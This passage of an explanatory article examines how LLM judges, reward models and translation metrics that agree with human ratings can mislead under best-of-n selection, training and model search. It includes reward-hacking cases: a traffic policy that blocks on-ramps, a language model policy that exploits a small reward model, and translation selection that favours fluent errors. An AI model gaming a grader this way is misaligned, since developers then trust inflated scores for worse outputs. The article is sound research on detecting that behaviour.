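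The damage from an error therefore depends on which output the grader misjudges and in which direction. An agreement study weights errors by how often they occur among ordinary outputs. Under optimization, however, wrongly failing a mediocre answer often does no harm, while overrating a terrible one can ruin the result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which sorts reward errors by their effect on training, counts an error as harmful if it ranks a bad output above the best one. It adds that a bad output scoring above the policy's current average, but below the best output, can also slow training, because the policy may get stuck producing similar answers.

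### What selection alone does to a correlation

A correlation can also fall with no exploitation, meaning no rise in scores that comes from the grader's errors instead of better outputs. Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal: both follow a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If a researcher keeps only the high-scoring outputs, the correlation among them is:

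correlation among selected outputs = rs / √(r²s² + 1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full set, and s is the standard deviation of scores among the selected outputs divided by that in the full set. In the top 1 percent by score, s is 0.31, so a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.38. Psychologists call this range restriction. The grader's errors are as large as before, but the selected outputs have such similar scores that the errors account for most of their differences in quality.

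The selected outputs are still much better than the rest. With all quantities in standard deviations:

gain in true quality = r × gain in score

The top 1 percent of outputs score 2.67 standard deviations above average, and their true quality is 2.13 standard deviations above average. A developer who measures the improvement by the grader's scores would overstate it by a quarter, but the true improvement is still large.

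The lower correlation does matter if the developer wants to keep choosing among the top outputs. Given two outputs from the full set, the grader ranks them correctly about 80 percent of the time. Given two from the top 1 percent, it ranks them correctly only about 61 percent of the time, which isn't much better than chance.

A researcher who rates a batch of optimized outputs and finds a correlation of 0.38 with the grader's scores therefore hasn't shown that the optimization exploited the grader. The average human rating is more informative. If r was 0.8 on ordinary outputs and the grader scores the selected outputs 2.67 standard deviations above average, their human ratings should be about 2.1 standard deviations above average. If they were only half a standard deviation above average, that would mean the grader's errors are concentrated among its high scores.

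Range restriction is also a poor explanation for e-rater's lower correlation with readers on the trick essays. The readers' scores on those essays had a standard deviation of about 1.5, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 on ordinary essays. This wider spread should have made a high correlation easier to achieve.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring arithmetic above depends on how often the grader makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the grader's score as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens to quality as a developer keeps raising the score an output must exceed to be kept.

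Whether agreement holds on optimized outputs depends on the tail of the grader's error distribution. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial returns, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two light-tailed quantities have an enormous sum, both are probably large, whereas with heavy-tailed quantities, one is probably enormous and the other ordinary. A grader's score is the sum of the answer's true quality and the grader's error, so if the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous score most likely reflects an enormous error on an ordinary answer.

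Kwa and colleagues prove that if the grader's errors are independent of true quality and have a light enough tail, the average quality of the selected outputs rises without limit as the selection threshold rises, provided quality itself has no upper limit. They also prove that if the errors are independent but heavy-tailed, and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality eventually falls back to what it was before any selection.

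The table compares two graders whose scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality on ordinary outputs. True quality is normally distributed in both cases. One grader's errors are also normally distributed, and the other's follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

| Share of outputs kept | True quality with normal errors | True quality with heavy-tailed errors |
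|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Top 1% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The figures are standard deviations above the average ordinary output. Under mild selection, the graders do not differ. With heavy-tailed errors, quality peaks when the developer keeps about the top 2 percent and declines under stricter selection, so among the highest-scoring outputs a higher score indicates lower quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this a strong Goodhart regime, unlike a weak one, where further optimization is merely useless. An agreement study with 100 outputs would be unlikely to distinguish the two graders, because it would contain about one output from the top 1 percent.

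Real graders may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 passages written by a chatbot, and searched for strings with extreme scores. The scores on the chatbot's passages were roughly normal, and the search produced only small gains. One set of scores on random strings was ambiguous. The evidence favours light tails, but it concerns the scores rather than the errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

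An LLM judge that marks out of 10 can't make an unbounded error, so the strict form of the heavy-tailed disaster can't happen. But the judge can still give a terrible answer 10 out of 10, as in the example with answer C.

Light-tailed errors are also not enough if their size depends on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues describe a grader that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones. Its errors are all light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go mostly to middling answers that the grader overrated, so the average quality of the selected answers stays middling however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues expect errors to depend on quality in practice, and they suspect this is why other researchers have seen quality fall in training even though reward models appear to have light tails.

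### What a correlation guarantees

A developer who has measured a correlation of 0.8 usually doesn't know how the grader's errors are distributed, but can still work out how much improvement the correlation guarantees in the worst case.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward in a way that closely resembles an agreement study. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behavior of the base policy, which is the system before optimization. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy did, so a policy that improves the true reward only slightly doesn't count as reward hacking.

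They then prove a lower limit on the change in true quality. With both gains in standard deviations of the base policy's outputs:

gain in true quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the optimized system's outputs have moved from the base policy's. It is calculated by dividing each output's probability under the optimized system by its probability under the base policy, averaging this ratio over the optimized system's outputs, and subtracting 1. If the two systems behave identically, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. If the optimized system mostly produces answers that the base policy gave one time in a thousand, the divergence is in the hundreds. The theorem gives no guarantee if the optimized system produces any output that the base policy never would.

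Best-of-n makes a convenient test case, because its divergence depends only on n (so long as there are no tied scores). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives it:

χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1

If the scores are normally distributed, the expected gain in score from best-of-n is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for n = 5 and 1.89 for n = 21. This gain grows more slowly than the square root of the divergence, which grows roughly with the square root of n, so the penalty must eventually exceed the gain. Guaranteed improvement ends after n = 5 for r = 0.5, after n = 21 for r = 0.8, and after n = 57 for r = 0.9.

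These numbers are low, but they are limits on what r guarantees, not forecasts of failure. They show only that the correlation by itself can't rule out a decline. If score and quality were jointly normal with r = 0.8, best-of-22 would raise true quality by about 1.5 standard deviations, and larger n would raise it further.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst case exactly. Their formula gives a somewhat higher guarantee in the range where improvement is certain, but the guarantee ends at the same n. In that worst case, for best-of-22 and r = 0.8, true quality rises with the score up to about the 86th percentile and then falls, until the highest-scoring 3 percent of outputs are worse than average. A grader that rewards confident detail could behave this way, because good answers have such detail and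 the most elaborate fabrications have even more. A sample of 50 ordinary outputs would contain only one or two from that top 3 percent.

Sampling error in ordinary agreement studies weakens the guarantee further. If a study of 50 outputs finds a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 0.67, and at that correlation, improvement is guaranteed only up to n = 10. These studies also pool answers to many prompts, while best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt. If part of the correlation comes from differences between prompts, the gain in score is smaller and the guarantee ends sooner.

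### Five systems that optimized a proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the correlation breaks down in practice, using four fairly realistic settings and one toy example. In each, they chose a sensible base policy, confirmed that the proxy and true rewards were correlated on its behaviour, and trained a policy on the proxy alone.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward of the base policy | True reward after training on the proxy |
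|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | Is a small, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes (toy example) | Rewards standing where all the plants look wet | 5.86 | 2.35 |

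The units differ between rows, and a higher number is always better. The figures are medians of five training runs.

The traffic case shows most clearly how a good correlation can fail. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The trained policy used the few autonomous cars it controlled to block the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so data on normal driving provided almost no evidence about whether speed was still a good measure when cars stopped there indefinitely.

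The language-model experiment is the closest to using an LLM grader, but it doesn't show that people would have liked the answers less. Its "true" reward came from a reference grader, a larger and stronger reward model that stood in for true quality. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a policy could hack this larger model under enough optimization pressure, so they did not train a policy on it for comparison.

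The experiments also can't show how often graders fail. Three of the settings come from earlier research that chose them as examples of reward hacking, and the tomato example exists to illustrate it. The policies in the table were also trained without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Such a penalty is common in language-model training, and it prevented the collapse in the language-model setting. The results do establish that a proxy can pass a correlation test on ordinary behaviour, yet optimizing for it can still make a system worse than it was before training.

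### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Even if a surrogate predicts the outcome well in untreated patients, a treatment that improves the surrogate can do harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

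The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo in about 1,500 patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo. In a 1996 article on surrogate endpoints, Fleming and DeMets discussed this and similar failures and argued that a surrogate's correlation with the outcome is not enough to justify using it in place of the outcome. A treatment can act on the surrogate without affecting the cause of the disease, they wrote, or can affect the outcome in ways that the surrogate doesn't capture.

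The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help predict the outcome. Similarly, once a researcher knows the score a grader gave an output, knowing whether the output was produced before or after optimization should not help predict its true quality.

Best-of-n meets this condition for any single prompt, because it selects on the score alone. A chosen answer that scores 9 is no better or worse, on average, than any other answer to that prompt that scores 9. But high scores may have been rare in the agreement study, in which case nobody knows how good answers that score 9 actually are. Training carries the same risk, and it can also change the average quality of answers that score 9, because the policy may learn to get that score with answers the original system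 would almost never have written.

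## Using the grader to choose among outputs

To pick the best of several answers to one prompt, a grader has to rank those answers. Most agreement studies pool answers to many prompts, so a grader can also raise its agreement by telling easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose an LLM judge gave 90 points to every answer to an easy prompt and 50 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores would probably correlate well with human ratings, but they would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

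### Between prompts and within them

A researcher can separate the two abilities by splitting each score into two parts:

score = prompt average + remainder

The prompt average is the mean score of all the answers to that prompt, and the remainder is how far one answer lies above or below it. Human ratings split the same way. Best-of-n depends only on the remainders, because the prompt average is the same for every answer in the batch. The correlation over a whole sample mixes the two parts:

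overall r = r_b × √(Bg × Bh) + r_w × √(Wg × Wh)

Here r_b is the correlation between the grader's prompt averages and the human ones, and r_w, the within-prompt correlation, is the correlation between the grader's and the human scores after subtracting each one's prompt average. Bg and Bh are the shares of the variance in the grader's and the human scores that come from differences between prompts, and Wg and Wh are the shares that come from differences between answers to the same prompt.

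The benefit of the selection itself is called recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the grader captures:

recovery = (quality of the grader's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random choices)

Each term is an average over many prompts. Recovery is 100 percent if the grader always picks the best answer, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. For example, suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the grader gives all four the same high score, the developer has to pick one at random, which yields an average quality of 0.74. The grader correctly scored all four answers as good, but its recovery on that prompt is zero.

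If score and quality are jointly normal within each prompt and there are no ties, expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation r for any n, because the gain in quality is r times the gain in score.

### A judge with 21 percent recovery

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured these quantities on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers from Meta's Llama models. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The quality labels came with an earlier release of the data, and Landesberg accepted them as a stand-in for true quality.

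| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to one prompt with tied scores | 67% |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best answer | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Random choice would find the best of four answers about a quarter of the time, so the judge was only slightly better than chance.

Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. By the formula above, the ranking of answers within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that could not rank answers to the same prompt could therefore have reached about 0.41, and few readers of an agreement study would notice the difference.

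Ties also made it harder to choose the best answer. GPT-5 could give any whole-number score up to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99 percent of the time. Averaging five scores per answer cut that to 29 percent but raised the accuracy of the judge's choices by only three percentage points.

Landesberg also recalibrated the scores of five judges, rescaling them to match the quality labels more closely. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but left recovery practically unchanged, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers. A developer can therefore improve the result of an agreement study without making the grader any better at selection.

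Including bad answers has a similar effect. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2 percent, but the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

Some judges did much better than GPT-5. The table shows five that Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
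|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Overall correlation ranks these judges almost correctly, so it helps somewhat in choosing between them. However, it overstates how well each judge selects outputs, by an amount that varies from judge to judge. With normally distributed scores, the worst-case guarantee for best-of-n holds up to n = 4 at a correlation of 0.47, but only up to n = 2 at 0.27.

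The gap also depends on the kind of prompt. On 512 mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, most of the variation was between answers to the same problem. The overall correlation was 0.38, close to the within-prompt correlation of 0.30, and recovery was 30 percent. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a collection for testing graders, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87 percent, so recovery is not always low with LLM judges.

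### Scoring answers alone or in pairs

In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored one answer at a time (pointwise judging). Landesberg compared this with showing it both answers together (pairwise judging) on 7,000 matched pairs. Pairwise judging cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Where the separate scores had tied but the labels favoured one answer, pairwise judging picked that answer 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many answers that had received the same coarse score. The sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery somewhat for both methods.

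Pairwise judging lost its advantage in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. Landesberg had the judge compare every pair of answers, which takes six comparisons per prompt instead of four separate scores. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3 percent with pairwise judging and 26.2 percent with pointwise judging. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 68.6 percent with pairwise judging and 79.8 percent with pointwise. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens.

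These samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery of 79.8 percent is nearly four times its figure in the main experiment, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But they are a good reason not to assume that a method that works for two answers will work for four.

Pairwise judges can also pass a basic sanity check and still select poorly. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical answers to see whether they would prefer one. Two Qwen models never did in 102 trials with either of two prompts. The researchers then replaced one copy with a worse answer. The judges picked the better answer 82 and 87 percent of the time with a neutral prompt, but only 59 and 79 percent with a stricter one, counting ties as failures.

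In a larger test of 485 items, another judge met the researchers' thresholds overall. But with the strict prompt, it picked the designated answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions. A developer who used this judge for best-of-n on prompts with precise instructions would gain much less than the overall result suggests.

### A pilot with fresh answers from one model

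Developers who use best-of-n usually draw all the answers from one model. Landesberg did the same in a pilot with 24 prompts, drawing four new answers to each from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the stronger GPT-5.2 was the reference grader. The overall correlation was 0.70, which many researchers would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2 percent.

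The pilot's recovery figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 prompts. In the main experiment, the 95 percent interval extended about two percentage points either side of 21.0 percent. If recovery varied as much from prompt to prompt in the pilot, its interval would extend about 30 points either side, so true recovery could easily have been 20 percent. The pilot also measured agreement with another model rather than with people. It is weak evidence that selection achieved nothing, but better evidence that a high overall correlation can accompany a low correlation within prompts.

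In Landesberg's experiments, a fixed judge chose once among answers from fixed models. The experiments did not include repeated optimization, in which a system changes in response to the judge's scores. They therefore show how much a judge's ordinary errors worsen the selection, but not what happens when a system learns to cause those errors.

### Choosing translations with a quality metric

Machine translation researchers have longer experience with selection, because they have built automatic quality metrics, which are graders in the sense used here, for decades. Simple metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Neural metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are networks trained to predict human quality ratings. Some neural metrics, called quality estimation metrics, need only the source text and the translation.

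With a quality estimation metric, a developer can run ordinary best-of-n. Most other metrics need a human translation for comparison, and a system translating a new text has none. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this as follows:

1. The translation system generates n candidate translations of the same text.
2. The program treats each candidate in turn as if it were the human translation.
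3. The metric scores every candidate against each of these stand-ins, which takes about n² comparisons, or roughly 16,000 for n = 128.
4. The program averages each candidate's scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes its name from statistics, where risk means expected loss. If the candidates represent the range of plausible translations, the chosen translation has the lowest expected loss according to the metric. In practice, this favours a translation that resembles many of the others. The usual alternative, greedy decoding, produces a single translation by always choosing the most likely next token.

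MBR selects translations that score well on a chosen metric, so a higher score on that metric is weak evidence of better quality. Researchers often reported a different metric instead. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested whether this solves the problem. They generated 128 candidates per text with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many metrics.

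Selecting outputs with MetricX, which counts errors, lowered the average MetricX score from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.66. Scores on most of the other neural metrics also improved. XCOMET-XXL, for example, rose from 82.3 to 85.5 on a 100-point scale. COMET and BLEURT fell slightly. A team that selected with MetricX and reported XCOMET-XXL would have appeared to have independent confirmation of the improvement.

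The human ratings did not confirm it. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting translations with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, it did significantly worse. Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias, meaning that the metric used for selection and metrics related to it overestimate the quality of the translations it selects.

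One Chinese sentence shows how the bias arises. A customer asks whether an order has been shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. The greedy translation was slightly awkward but correct, and the rater gave it one error point. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a version that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and it received 11 error points.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR can reward such mistakes because MetricX compares candidates only with one another, without using the source text. If many candidates contain the same fluent mistake, they raise each other's scores. The ratings fit this explanation fairly well. Single-metric selection generally improved fluency for the widely used languages, while accuracy got worse for most language pairs.

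Combining metrics worked better. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics, averaged the ranks and kept the candidate with the best average. One combination significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human ratings and was the best method for five of the six language pairs. Metrics that make different errors are less likely to overrate the same bad translation. For instance, CometKiwi and COMET both scored the out-of-stock version below the greedy one.

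The study is limited because only one person rated each translation and all the translations came from one model. Earlier studies, by contrast, found that people preferred MBR with a single metric to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think the difference may be due to better translation models, since selecting with a metric that mainly rewards fluency helps little once the system writes fluently.

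### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. The interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and indirect if it filters the training data or supplies a training signal. In the paper's experiments, direct interference distorted scores more than filtering did.

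They tested direct interference using the translation model Tower-v2, with 20 candidate translations per text. Besides the usual metrics, they tried two language models built as judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. The table shows the results for Chinese to English. Higher scores are always better.

| Method of selection | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
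| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each grader gave its highest average score to its own selections. The two LLM judges also rated each other's selections above the greedy translations, while COMET and chrF rated the judges' selections below the greedy translations. Without human ratings, we can't tell which graders were right. But the experiment shows that a second LLM judge may agree with the first for reasons that other metrics don't capture.

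Averages can also hide where the disagreement lies. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues compared the translations selected with COMET to the greedy translations, one text at a time. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of the change for about 63 percent of texts. For about a third, COMET scored the selected translation higher than the greedy one but chrF did not. A minority of texts therefore produced most of the apparent conflict.

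In the 2024 contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET's score from other metrics' scores, using translations that COMET did not help select. When COMET has selected a translation, MintAdjust replaces COMET's score with the prediction. On the 2024 contest data, this barely helped overall. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277 on a measure of how well a metric's comparisons between systems match human ones. The gain was larger among the best systems, at 0.685 against 0.678, and some variants with other sets of metrics did better. Switching to a different single metric did not improve on COMET.

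Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organised the 2025 contest, warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that used metrics to choose among candidate translations. They combined five scores, including two from LLM judges, to reduce the bias. But learned metrics tend to correlate with one another, and some teams had already used the same LLM-judge method as a reward in training.

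The human results came out in November 2025 in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. For English to Icelandic, they gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 63.2 points out of 100 and Gemini 77.6. For English to Japanese, the scores were 79.9 and 85.8, respectively.

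The system's developers had also trained it on signals from a neural metric and an LLM judge, so the case involves more than selection. Kocmi and colleagues consider this training a possible cause of the drop. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidates.

The automatic ranking exaggerated Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead, but it was still a good system. The raters put it in or near the top group for English to Chinese, Korean and Italian, and it did best among the smaller open systems in 10 language pairs.

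The system's biggest drop from the automatic ranking to the human one probably has a different cause. For Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first automatically, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Several other systems scored almost as low or lower, and the organisers note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The metrics would probably miss that error even if no one had optimized for them.

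### Weak graders and exploited graders

A weak grader's scores are a poor guide to which answer is better, so its choices are close to random and the developer gains almost nothing from generating extra answers. GPT-5 was fairly weak in this sense in the Chatbot Arena experiment. Its recovery was low but clearly above zero, with a confidence interval from 18.9 to 23.3 percent, so selecting with it still improved the answers on average.

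An exploited grader systematically overrates some feature of bad answers, so a wider search finds more bad answers with that feature, and the chosen answers can become worse than random ones. The out-of-stock translation is a small example, because selecting by the metrics replaced a correct sentence with a wrong one.

The translation results as a whole are harder to classify. Kovacs and colleagues compared the selected translations with greedy ones, and a randomly drawn candidate is probably worse than a greedy translation. A metric could therefore have had positive recovery among the 128 candidates and still failed to beat greedy decoding. The neural metrics still correlated somewhat with the human ratings, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.34 for Chinese to English but only about 0.1 for English to Hindi. Most of the rated translations had already been through selection, which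 can lower a correlation even without exploitation.

Measuring recovery at several values of n can help distinguish the two problems. If a grader is merely noisy, with normally distributed errors, recovery stays at about the same low level however many answers it chooses from. If it overrates a rare kind of bad answer, recovery may start high and then fall sharply as n grows. In the earlier invented example, where the grader overrated an answer that made up 2 percent of outputs, recovery is 74 percent at n = 4, about zero at n = 19 and −176 percent at n = 100. A developer who tested that grader only at n = 4 would have good evidence for using it to choose among four answers, but almost none for using it to choose among a hundred.

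## Using the grader to choose or merge systems

Developers also use graders to choose between whole systems, such as prompts, merged models or snapshots of a model in training (checkpoints). Leaderboards compare systems from across a field in much the same way. In each case, the grader scores every candidate's answers to a set of prompts, and the candidate with the highest average wins.

A winner's average score has three parts:

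average score = true quality + grader bias + luck

Grader bias is how much the grader over- or underrates a system on prompts in general, perhaps because the system writes long answers. Luck comes mostly from which prompts are in the set.

Suppose a developer makes 200 merged models that are all equally good, and the grader is biased towards none of them. Each model's average score has a standard error of 0.02, which is roughly what 600 pass-or-fail prompts would give. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is typically 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 0.055 better than it is. Scoring the winner again on fresh prompts removes this error on average.

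Real merges differ in quality and in the grader's bias toward them. If true quality, bias and luck vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner appears 0.095 better than the average merge. A third of that lead is real, a third is bias and a third is luck. Retesting on fresh prompts removes the luck and cuts the lead to 0.063, half of which is bias. Testing on thousands more prompts would only make the estimate of 0.063 more precise. The developer needs a different measure, such as human ratings, to find the bias.

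### A merging search, step by step

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Their search, which popular open-source tools now include according to Sakana AI (2024), the company behind it, worked as follows:

1. They took three models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral 7B. One was good at Japanese and two were good at mathematics. For each, they calculated how its weights differed from the base model's.
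2. They gave each of the three models two settings, one for how strongly its differences count and one for what share of them to keep. The search therefore had six numbers to adjust.
3. For each choice of settings, a merging procedure dropped some of the differences, resolved cases where the models pulled a weight in opposite directions, and added the rest to the base model.
4. A script scored the merged model on 1,069 problems. An answer passed if its last number was correct and its reasoning was in Japanese. This score was the merge's "fitness".
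5. An evolutionary algorithm proposed new settings close to those that had scored well.
6. After 1,000 trials, Akiba and colleagues kept the merge with the highest score.

The winner then solved 52.0 percent of 250 other problems. The best of the three original models solved 30.0 percent, and a merge by the same procedure with standard settings solved 35.2 percent.

The separate test matters because a score on 1,069 problems has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good, independent merges would score about 5 points too high by chance. The actual inflation was probably smaller, since many of the trials produced similar merges. It does not affect the 52.0 percent from the separate test, but with 250 problems that figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

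Akiba and colleagues were less strict with two other models, which they built by stacking layers from different models. The order of the models mattered, so they tried every order and reported the best results, 36.4 and 55.2 percent. These two figures may be partly due to luck.

They also used a separate set of nine general tests of Japanese. The winning merge averaged 70.5, compared with 66.1 for the original Japanese model, so the search had not simply found a model that suited the script. But its score on one of the nine tests fell from 72.1 to 65.7. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single fitness score can miss such losses, particularly in how well a model follows instructions.

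### How much of a winner's lead is luck

Another merging method gives a rough idea of how much luck is involved in practice. In *Model Swarms*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with ten fine-tuned versions of one model and mixed pairs of them to make 20. They then adjusted the weights of each of the 20 in small steps, towards its own best version so far and the best version of any of them so far, and away from the worst. For most tasks, they used 200 questions to guide the search and 1,000 others to test the result.

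They also tested a plain average of the ten original models. Because it involved no search, any change in its score between the two sets of questions would reflect a difference in difficulty. Across eight of their nine tasks, the searched model beat the plain average by 13.3 points on the questions that guided the search and by 9.7 points on the new ones, so roughly a quarter of its apparent advantage was luck and the rest was real.

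Luck inflates the winning score more when systems are selected on fewer prompts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. After many rounds, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the program selected on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The program checked answers against known correct ones, so bias in an LLM judge can't explain the gap.

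Two published tools for prompt search, GEPA and MIPROv2, had the same problem. With 16 questions, they overstated their gains by up to 26 and 7 points, respectively. Developers searching for the best way to merge models are also tempted to save money by using fewer questions, because every trial means running a whole model on every prompt. *MERGE³* (2025) reduces the computation enough for the search to run on a home computer by using a much smaller set of questions and estimating from it how the model would do on the full set. Such estimates may reduce the effect of luck, but a developer should still test the selected model on other questions.

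The formula that Hu and Tang use for the expected overstatement is, in simpler notation:

overstatement = k × E² / √(S² + E²)

E is the standard error of each candidate's score, excluding any error that all candidates share. S is the standard deviation of their true qualities, and k is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. If the candidates are equally good, S is zero and the formula gives k × E, or 0.055 for the 200 merges. If they differ a lot, the best candidate usually gets the highest score and the overstatement is small.

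Using fresh questions corrects the reported gain more reliably than it improves the choice itself. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement of the gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Drawing new questions for every round of the search did not improve the final result in the one small experiment where they tried it.

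Reusing the same prompts can even be an advantage. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who has picked a checkpoint by its score and wants to know whether an update improves it. The old checkpoint's score is probably inflated by luck, so the update looks worse in comparison than it is when both are scored on the same prompts. This makes the developer less likely to accept a false improvement, though they may miss a real one.

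### The reusable holdout

A developer who tests every new idea on the same "fresh" prompts soon starts fitting systems to those prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to reuse one set many times. The developer works freely with a training set, while only a program can see the holdout set. Each time the developer asks about a system's average score, the program compares the averages on the two sets. It reports only that they are close or, if they differ, gives a corrected figure with some random noise added.

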